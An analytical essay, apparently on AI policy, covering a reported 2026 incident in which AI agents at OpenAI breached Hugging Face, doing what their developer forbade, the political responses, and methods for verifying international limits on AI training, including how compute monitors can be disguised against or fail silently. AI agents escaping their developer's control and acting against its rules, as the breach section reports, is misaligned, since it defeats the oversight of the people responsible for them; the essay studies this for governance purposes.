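An example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose two readers, Nora and Paul, both think there is a 30% chance that AI systems outside human control will cause a disaster within ten years unless governments act. Then they learn of a breach that did no serious harm.

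| | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a breach by now if the claim is true | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of such a breach by now if it is false | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the breach does no serious harm if the claim is true | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that the breach does no serious harm if it is false | 90% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.67 | 0.53 |
| Belief afterwards | 53% | 19% |

Nora gives the whole event a 48% chance if the claim is true (0.6 × 0.8) and an 18% chance if it is false (0.2 × 0.9), so she considers it 2.67 times as likely if the claim is true. Paul's figures are 24% and 45%, so the same news makes him less worried.

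They disagree about only two of the four chances. Paul thinks careless companies would have had a breach like this even if AI were fairly safe, and that a truly dangerous system would have done damage the first time. If he accepted Alexander's point about hurricanes and raised his 40% to 80%, he would end at 31%, almost where he started. If he accepted only Nora's 20% for a breach in a safe world, he would rise to 36%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so repeating the story of the breach will not bring them closer to agreement, but evidence about how often fairly safe systems break out might.

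### What the breach caused and what was already under way

OpenAI's pause has the clearest link to the Hugging Face breach. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also reported new security measures.

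Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, called the breach "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000 Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*. He also said that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt. He had already taken that position in June, before the breach, when he and OpenAI's chief scientist called for an international body able to slow frontier development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* covered that proposal, which followed a similar one from Anthropic. The pause is better evidence than Altman's remarks that the breach worried him, because it delayed work that his company wanted to do. Alexander thought that the pause also counted against the theory that OpenAI was using the breach as marketing.

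Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, is a weaker example of a convert. Ball had written at length against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. After the breach, Ball clarified this old view, saying that the criticisms had never extended to the bill's requirement for a kill switch, a means of shutting a model down. Ball had also agreed to join OpenAI before the breach, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June.

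More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Fortune (2026) linked it to alarm inside the companies. The breach probably brought in signatures, but company leaders were already moving in this direction, as the June proposals show. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* called pacing unrealistic and mostly about political control of AI.

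The AI Kill Switch Act is the easiest case to misread, because the breach gave the bill publicity but cannot have inspired the draft. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the breach as a reason to pass it. But *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July. That was the last day of the attack and three days before anyone outside the two companies could have read about it.

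The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It is a domestic measure, like most of the measures that followed Three Mile Island. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes future cases in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, whereas the July breach happened in an internal test. Klonick noted that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that companies use only internally.

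On the same day, six other House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, and the White House said it was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). Officials had already been worried for months. In June, the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thought the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it added to earlier "wake-up moments", including the arrival of Mythos (Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026)).

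The resignations that autumn are harder to connect to the July breach. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The breach may have influenced both of them, but their complaints were broader than one incident.

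Polls cannot show how much the breach changed public opinion, because measuring that would require answers to the same questions from just before July. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A September poll by Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu's office was already citing 86% support for a shutdown requirement, which suggests that much of the concern predated it.

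### Was it an effective warning shot?

In 2026, MIRI set out criteria for a warning shot that would lead to effective action. Among other things, it would need to be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People would have to attribute it to AI, and it would have to provoke a backlash against further development rather than enthusiasm for more.

The breach was a timely warning because it came before any AI system had caused a catastrophe, but if Cotra's six-month estimate is right, governments have had little time to use it. It was unusually clear who was responsible, since OpenAI admitted responsibility and published the details. People like Klonick still blame the company more than the technology, which leads to different laws than blaming the technology would.

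The July breach was visceral for Altman and many AI researchers, but probably not for most other people. MIRI's team compared two kinds of cyberattack. The hack that cut off electricity in Ukraine was technically impressive, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States damaged no equipment, but Americans noticed it because it caused fuel shortages and panic buying. The July breach is more like the Ukrainian case because it caused no comparable disruption to Americans' daily lives.

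The attack took only days, but the news came out in pieces over six weeks. This may have dulled the first shock, although the investigators' report in August revived the alarm, as Platformer observed. Commentators disagreed about whether the breach was unexpected. Cotra listed five surprises, while Alexander called it "the world's most predictable thing". Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote of an "open secret" among AI developers about incidents like this one. Even if insiders expected the breach, it could still change the minds of legislators who did not.

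Backlash is the weakest point. Some of the response favoured slowing down, including the letter and OpenAI's pause. But Delangue found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had managed this by themselves, and he asked for money to build more AI defences. Even Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the Kill Switch Act, promised that the bill would let "American AI accelerate". By MIRI's standard, a law that makes people more comfortable with faster development would be a poor result.

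### A danger announced without harm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No one had yet been harmed. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

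Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026), but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply.

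The two disclosures support different claims. The Hugging Face breach is evidence about whether developers can control their models, because agents did things that their developer had forbidden. The cryptography case, in which the companies have reported no disobedience, shows that models can discover weaknesses with very wide consequences. That matters even to people who think developers can keep their models under control.

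Supporters and opponents of limits can also both cite this incident. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so others will probably make them too, and one company's silence cannot protect anyone for long. A supporter can argue that only a rule covering every developer would provide enough time. An opponent can reply that it is already too late for such a rule to contain the knowledge, and that it makes more sense to replace the old cryptography quickly.

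By MIRI's criteria, the announcement was timely and clearly attributable to AI, and the fall in Bitcoin's price suggests that it surprised investors. But it was hardly visceral for people who owned no Bitcoin. It is also unlikely to cause much backlash, because switching to the newer standards would fix the problem without restraining AI. Both companies have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs.

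## Whether compliance can be checked

Alarm about AI will not produce an agreement if each government expects the other to cheat. In 2025, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, partly because China might carry on (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Engineers can test whether verification works before anyone signs a treaty, so this is one of the few points in the dispute that experiments could largely settle.

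### Two tasks

Inspectors would have to show that a country's declared data centres do only what the agreement allows, and that the country has no large undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the first task into two steps. Inspectors confirm that an operator ran the models, data and code it reported, and then check that those comply with the rules.

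Neither task is much use alone. A country could let inspectors watch every chip in its known data centres and still train a forbidden model elsewhere.

Some agreements would be harder to check than others. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check several kinds but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

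### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easier part to check. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would be enough to control new supply today, because in the worst case governments could halt production.

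The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. The system would not cover existing phones and laptops. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to enlist in secret.

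*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where a chip is. Inspectors could immediately start visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, the chip can answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This second method would spare the owner an inspection, but it probably requires chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

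Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The data centres in its separate catalogue of the largest sites house only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are attributed to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

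Inspectors would have to look for the rest by their power use and cooling equipment. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, fit in a small building, but they draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. In the one satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Inspectors could not rule out that a government was deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

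### What the missing 1.5% could do

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says Plan A's system would track 98.5% of chips, which matches Scott Alexander's estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5%. That would be much better than today's public records. At the current count of 20.2 million chips, about 303,000 would remain untracked.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each missing chip matched an H100, the missing chips would provide at least 7.5% as much compute as those three companies had.

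How much that matters depends on the treaty. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The time needed for a forbidden run is then:

time in seconds = size of the run ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

MIRI's draft agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

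| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Would inspectors find one site this size? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Probably not by satellite | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless someone hid it deliberately | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely, but not certainly | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 303,000 | Depends on how many sites hold them | 2.3 hours | 3 months |

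The same inspectors could therefore be good enough for one treaty but not nearly good enough for another. A site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in a month but could not reach the looser limit in a lifetime. Strict limits protect better against a dangerous model, but a cheat needs to hide far less to break them. As training came to require less compute, governments would have to lower the looser limit, which would make it easier to break in secret too.

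The bottom row assumes that one cheat owns every missing chip and can make them all work together. In practice, many would be broken, badly recorded or scattered among honest owners. But a fixed percentage means more chips as the world total grows. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that would be 3 million, compared with about 500,000 in the secret project in one branch of the scenario.

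The 98.5% is a forecast for a system that does not exist. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* noted that the team was still correcting the plan and its supplements in late September 2026. The optimistic end of the team's range leaves only 0.1% of compute unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million chips would be 5% of today's total, more than three times the 1.5% that the team expects to miss.

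### Watching declared data centres

If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can insist that its owner switch it off, since it is fairly easy to confirm that a building has no power. But most proposals would let companies keep running existing models for customers (inference) while forbidding them to train new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. They can't simply read everything, because the operator has trade secrets and private conversations to protect.

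Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It computes short digital fingerprints of all the data that passes. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the corresponding data in a secure facility. If the operator had altered the data, it would not match the fingerprints.

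That facility then repeats the declared work and compares the results. If the operator has misreported a fraction *p* of its records and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of records, so inspectors could monitor an enormous data centre with a much smaller one. But the same model can give slightly different outputs on two runs, and engineers must remove or account for those differences before inspectors can treat a mismatch as proof of falsification.

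The two governments would also have to trust the computers that do the checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side repeat the work on chips it trusts. The two sides would then compare results under controls that keep the data confidential.

A cruder method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. In large-scale training, many groups work on copies of the same model and must constantly exchange updates to it. During inference, each group can answer questions without data from the others.

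*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) works through the figures for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections to the model come to 1.34 terabytes per training step. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds handles about 270 billion bytes a second. If 72 chips each produce 10,000 word fragments a second for users, at two bytes per fragment, they need only about 1.4 million bytes a second. A bandwidth limit between those two rates would allow inference and make ordinary training impractically slow.

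Other methods measure a chip's electricity use or build a meter into the chip itself. Built-in meters could give inspectors the smallest margin of error, but they would take the longest to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers began now, enough chips would have meters by 2032 at the earliest. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature.

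### What the experiments found

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a MIRI researcher, tested the link limit on two computers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second from one computer to the other, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. Generating images was the most demanding permitted task, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from the permitted tasks, except that loading a model before using it briefly exceeded the limit.

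The difference is large enough that it would probably persist in a real data centre, but the experiment leaves more important doubts. The monitoring program ran on the operator's own computers, so a dishonest operator could have made it report anything. The method may also miss reinforcement learning, because most of the computation involved is inference. And it cannot show whether a chip is running a permitted model or a forbidden one.

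Amodo Design, an engineering company, has started to build hardware that would take such measurements without relying on the operator. It has made a prototype that limits traffic with a separate network processor, and physical taps that copy the data passing along a cable. Amodo also tried to prove that it had wiped the memory of a rack of chips. Verified wipes would stop an operator from building up a forbidden model a little at a time. The first attempt took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, so the method needs much more work.

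Several groups have tried to recognise training from a chip's behaviour. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari identified hidden training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. They used telemetry, a chip's own readings of its power, temperature and activity. Telemetry costs almost nothing to collect, but it reaches the inspector through software that the operator controls.

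Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip hosted by Amodo. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip's power use changes briefly with each model update.

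Kimpson used the same kind of chip and sensor, but his monitor learned what the operator's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. When he ran it continuously for a day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

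That is an excellent result for one chip, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre had its own monitor with that rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips before deciding to investigate. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and he recorded less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day.

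A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In one version of the experiment, the sample of declared work was incomplete in a way that made the monitor too tolerant. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have thought it was working. Kimpson recommends running some training from time to time to check that the monitor reacts.

All these tests concern what the chips did. Inspectors may also need to know whether a model is dangerous, but developers will not hand over their most valuable models for testing. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic to demonstrate a way to run the test questions on the model inside protected hardware. The tester gets the results without seeing the model's parameters, and the developer does not see the questions. However, the three organisations were cooperating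 willingly, and Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not protect such secrets from a well-funded government.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Governments already know how to use human inspectors, who can find things that sensors can't. Since 1978, American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) gives both as examples to follow but notes that no state has ever demanded an inspection of the second kind. Such inspections may not deter violations if governments are too cautious to demand them.

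Whistleblowers are most useful against large secret projects. As an invented example, suppose each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people would then have a 99% chance of being reported within the year, while one with 50 people would have about a 39% chance. A government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. To make reporting more likely, Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

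MIRI's halt would depend more on people than Plan A would, because it also bans some research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But turning such ideas into a frontier model takes far more chips, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills.

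### Four rungs

A verification method has to pass through four stages before a government could rely on it for security. Someone first designs it on paper, then shows in a laboratory that it works when the operator is honest. Next, it has to work against an operator determined to cheat. Finally, rival states have to try it on each other.

| Method | Furthest point reached by December 2026 |
|---|---|
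| Traffic fingerprints and re-running samples | Paper design, with prototypes of some parts |
| Limits on links between chips | Laboratory test on four chips |
| Telemetry | Laboratory test on nine types of chip |
| Supply current | Laboratory test on one chip at a time |
| Testing a model inside protected hardware | Demonstration between willing partners |
| Finding undeclared data centres | Searches for sites that were not hiding |
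| Meters built into chips | Paper design |
| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Long use in other fields, none under an AI treaty |

Several methods have reached the second rung and a few have partly reached the third, but none has publicly reached the fourth. In several of these experiments, researchers tried to disguise forbidden training. The monitors caught most attempts but did much worse against some disguises they had not been prepared for. In the supply-current and link tests, the same people designed the disguises and tested the monitors, and they did not keep adapting the disguises until one worked, as a government would.

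The laboratory results should change a reader's mind less than their accuracy suggests. Most people who doubt that rival states could verify an AI agreement would still expect a sensor to recognise undisguised training on one chip. If such a result is 95% likely when verification between rivals is workable and 70% likely when it isn't, it multiplies the odds that verification is workable by only 1.36. A reader who thought workable verification was 30% likely should now think it about 37% likely. Failure would have been much more informative, because a method that misses undisguised training could not detect training that an operator is trying to hide.

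### The optimists' and sceptics' readings

Optimists point out that one or two people with borrowed chips carried out most of these experiments. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months, and Plan A estimates that the necessary technology will take one or two years. If a few researchers can do this much, a government programme might solve the remaining problems, as seismologists did for detecting underground nuclear tests.

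Their second argument is that giving inspectors more access can make up for technology that isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. But a sufficiently frightened government could admit inspectors at once, gather its chips into a few buildings and turn off whatever nobody could check. The methods could then improve while the agreement was in force. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

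Sceptics can accept all of these experimental results and still argue that the unsolved problems are the hardest and that a treaty needs all of them solved together. A monitor that works perfectly on declared chips cannot detect a building that inspectors don't know about. McBride and Thierer expect governments and companies to refuse the access that would make up for immature technology. Six layers also give less protection than they seem to if they share a weakness, for example if all three layers that rely on people depend on the courage of the same few engineers.

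Both sides are partly right, depending on which task they mean. The remaining problems with checking declared data centres look like engineering problems, and money would probably help a great deal in solving them. Better sensors may not help much with finding small hidden sites, because the smaller the site, the less there is to detect. An agreement that tolerated small violations would therefore be much more likely to work than one that had to prevent them all.

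### A test both sides could accept

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Such a trial would change minds only if optimists and sceptics had both accepted its terms before anyone knew the result.

A test of monitoring could use a working data centre with a few thousand current chips. One team would run it and try to train a forbidden model, with full control of the software, plenty of time and a large prize for succeeding. A second team would monitor it using only the access that a treaty would give. The organisers would randomly choose the weeks in which the first team cheated, so the monitors would also have to recognise honest operation.

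Both sides would agree on a pass mark:

- The monitors must catch 29 cheating attempts in a row. If their true success rate were 90% or lower, they would have less than a 5% chance of doing that.
- They must not raise more than an agreed number of false alarms for the whole site, perhaps one a month.
- They must not learn any of the trade secrets that the organisers had planted in the system.

A separate exercise would test whether searchers can find undeclared sites. A government would hide clusters of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents among its ordinary buildings, and searchers would have a year to find them without help from the people who hid them. Building the largest cluster would be expensive, so the government might have to disguise part of an existing data centre instead. The results would show how strict a limit inspectors could enforce, which matters more than a pass or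 fail.

A sceptic might give the data-centre trial a 10% chance of passing if verification between rivals is unworkable and a 70% chance if it is workable. Someone who accepted those figures and thought verification had a 30% chance of being workable should raise that estimate to 75% after a pass and lower it to about 13% after a failure. Before the trial, optimists should accept the fall after a failure as readily as the rise after a pass.

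The fourth rung would require the American and Chinese governments to take part. American inspectors could monitor a small cluster in China that did no sensitive work, while Chinese inspectors monitored a similar one in the United States. This would be a poor test of the sensors, but it would show whether officials let the inspectors in, how long they argued about the first alarm, and whether the inspectors were still there a year later.

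## How to tell whether the United States and China mean what they say

Inspectors can check a data centre only after a government agrees to let them in. Until then, the United States and China must judge each other by what they say and do. In 2026 their leaders met three times and spoke warmly about managing AI risks together. In the same months, the two governments argued over stolen technology, and the United States tightened its controls on chips. Political scientists have long studied which of a rival's words and actions are credible.

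### Tying hands and sinking costs

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. A costly signal is an action burdensome enough to deter a state that intends to cheat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they take on the burden at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, meaning that no leader sends a signal and then backs down when challenged.

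*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the older idea, tying hands, to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was trying in the 1950s to explain how the United States could convince others that it would fight for distant allies. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) added installment costs, which a state keeps incurring in the future, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but may partly recover later.

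*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples of installment costs include recording how data centres use their chips. It also discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot until a competitor had released a similar one. Anthropic lost customers by waiting, so the delay was stronger evidence of its caution than a statement of principles would have been.

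Fearon studied how states make threats believable. A state that wants an AI agreement has to make its restraint believable, a problem Andrew Kydd studied in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Kydd's main case was the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and admitted American inspectors. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops from the Soviet armed forces. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would hardly have given up forces he needed for it, while one who planned no attack could spare them.

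### What a cheat could afford

A signal separates honest states from cheats when both of these hold:

cost to an honest state < what it gains by being believed

cost to a cheat > what the cheat gains by being believed

Suppose two governments are considering a cap on AI training. An honest government gains 10 points if its rival believes it, because the cap then works. A government that plans to cheat gains 15 if it is believed, because its rival slows down while it keeps training. The numbers here are invented.

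| Act | Net result for an honest state | Net result for a cheat | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech (cost 0.1) | +9.9 | +14.9 | Both |
| A payment into a joint fund (cost 8) | +2 | +7 | Both |
| A larger payment (cost 12) | −2 | +3 | Only the cheat |
| Inspection access (cost 4 in exposed secrets) | +6 | −9 | Only the honest state |

The last row assumes that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat. A cheat who is caught gains nothing from being believed and loses another 10 points through sanctions, so a cheat's expected payoff is 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 − 4, or −9.

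Requiring a larger payment does not help, because a state that plans to cheat has more to gain than an honest one and will outbid it. Money and troops work better in the crises Fearon studied, because a government that is really willing to fight for a territory usually values it more and will commit more of both to prove it. Inspection access works because it harms a cheating state in a way that it does not harm an honest one.

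The result depends on how likely inspectors are to discover cheating. With these figures, a government that planned to cheat would still accept inspections if the chance of discovery were below 44%. Offering access to a site where inspectors can see very little is therefore not much better evidence of a government's intentions than a speech.

Refusing access is weaker evidence of a plan to cheat than it seems. If the honest government feared spying so much that access would lower its payoff by 12 points, it would refuse too, and its rival would learn nothing from the refusal. In the test ban talks, the Soviet Union would allow only two or three inspections a year, which could have reflected a wish for secrecy as easily as a plan to cheat. Monitoring devices that keep the operator's data private would make access less harmful to honest states. Those states could then be more likely to offer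 it, which would make a refusal stronger evidence.

### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions both events. One contributor, Sun Chenghao, calls the nuclear statement a clear red line and a foundation for further agreements.

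The statement was weak evidence of what either government intended. Few leaders would want to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing not to. A government that secretly planned to automate its launch system would have agreed too, since the statement included no way to check compliance. Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, which leaves open how much AI can assist before a decision no longer counts as under human control.

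The statement made some later steps easier. Sun wants the two governments to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and to extend it to other strategic weapons. But he expects difficult verification and limited trust to hold such talks back.

The Geneva dialogue shows how easily talks can lapse without either government breaking a promise. The next official round, the first under President Trump, did not take place until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

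### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start an AI dialogue. In describing the summit, the American government stressed deals, while the Chinese government stressed a doctrine of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls that doctrine "a mutually useful ambiguity".

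US and Chinese teams negotiating trade in New York in September also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). There, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for such incidents. The dialogue's next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

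The Washington summit had modest results. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

An alert channel can be much harder to use than to set up, because a government that sends an alert has to admit that it has lost control of something, perhaps before anyone else has noticed. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until Sweden detected the radiation. Observers would therefore learn much more from the first alert than from the announcement of the channel, especially if the sender could have kept the incident secret.

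The two countries have a poor record of communicating in a crisis. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The governments have not explained how they will keep communication from failing again. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that their public statements did not name who would staff the AI alert channel or describe what would happen after an alert.

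One test of American sincerity may already have happened. When American AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency before the announcement on 5 December. It is not publicly known whether it also warned Beijing. A warning would have been evidence of sincerity, because the US would have given up weaknesses it might otherwise have used for spying.

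The September agreement should make a reader only slightly more hopeful. Suppose two governments that seriously wanted to manage AI risks together would have reached it 90% of the time, and two that mainly wanted a successful summit would have reached it 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the governments were serious should now raise it to 34%.

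### Whether the November talks took place

The White House also said that the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue's purpose. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

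Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. But as of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the separate round of talks took place, or published a date, a list of participants or an outcome. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have treated the summit as a substitute for the talks.

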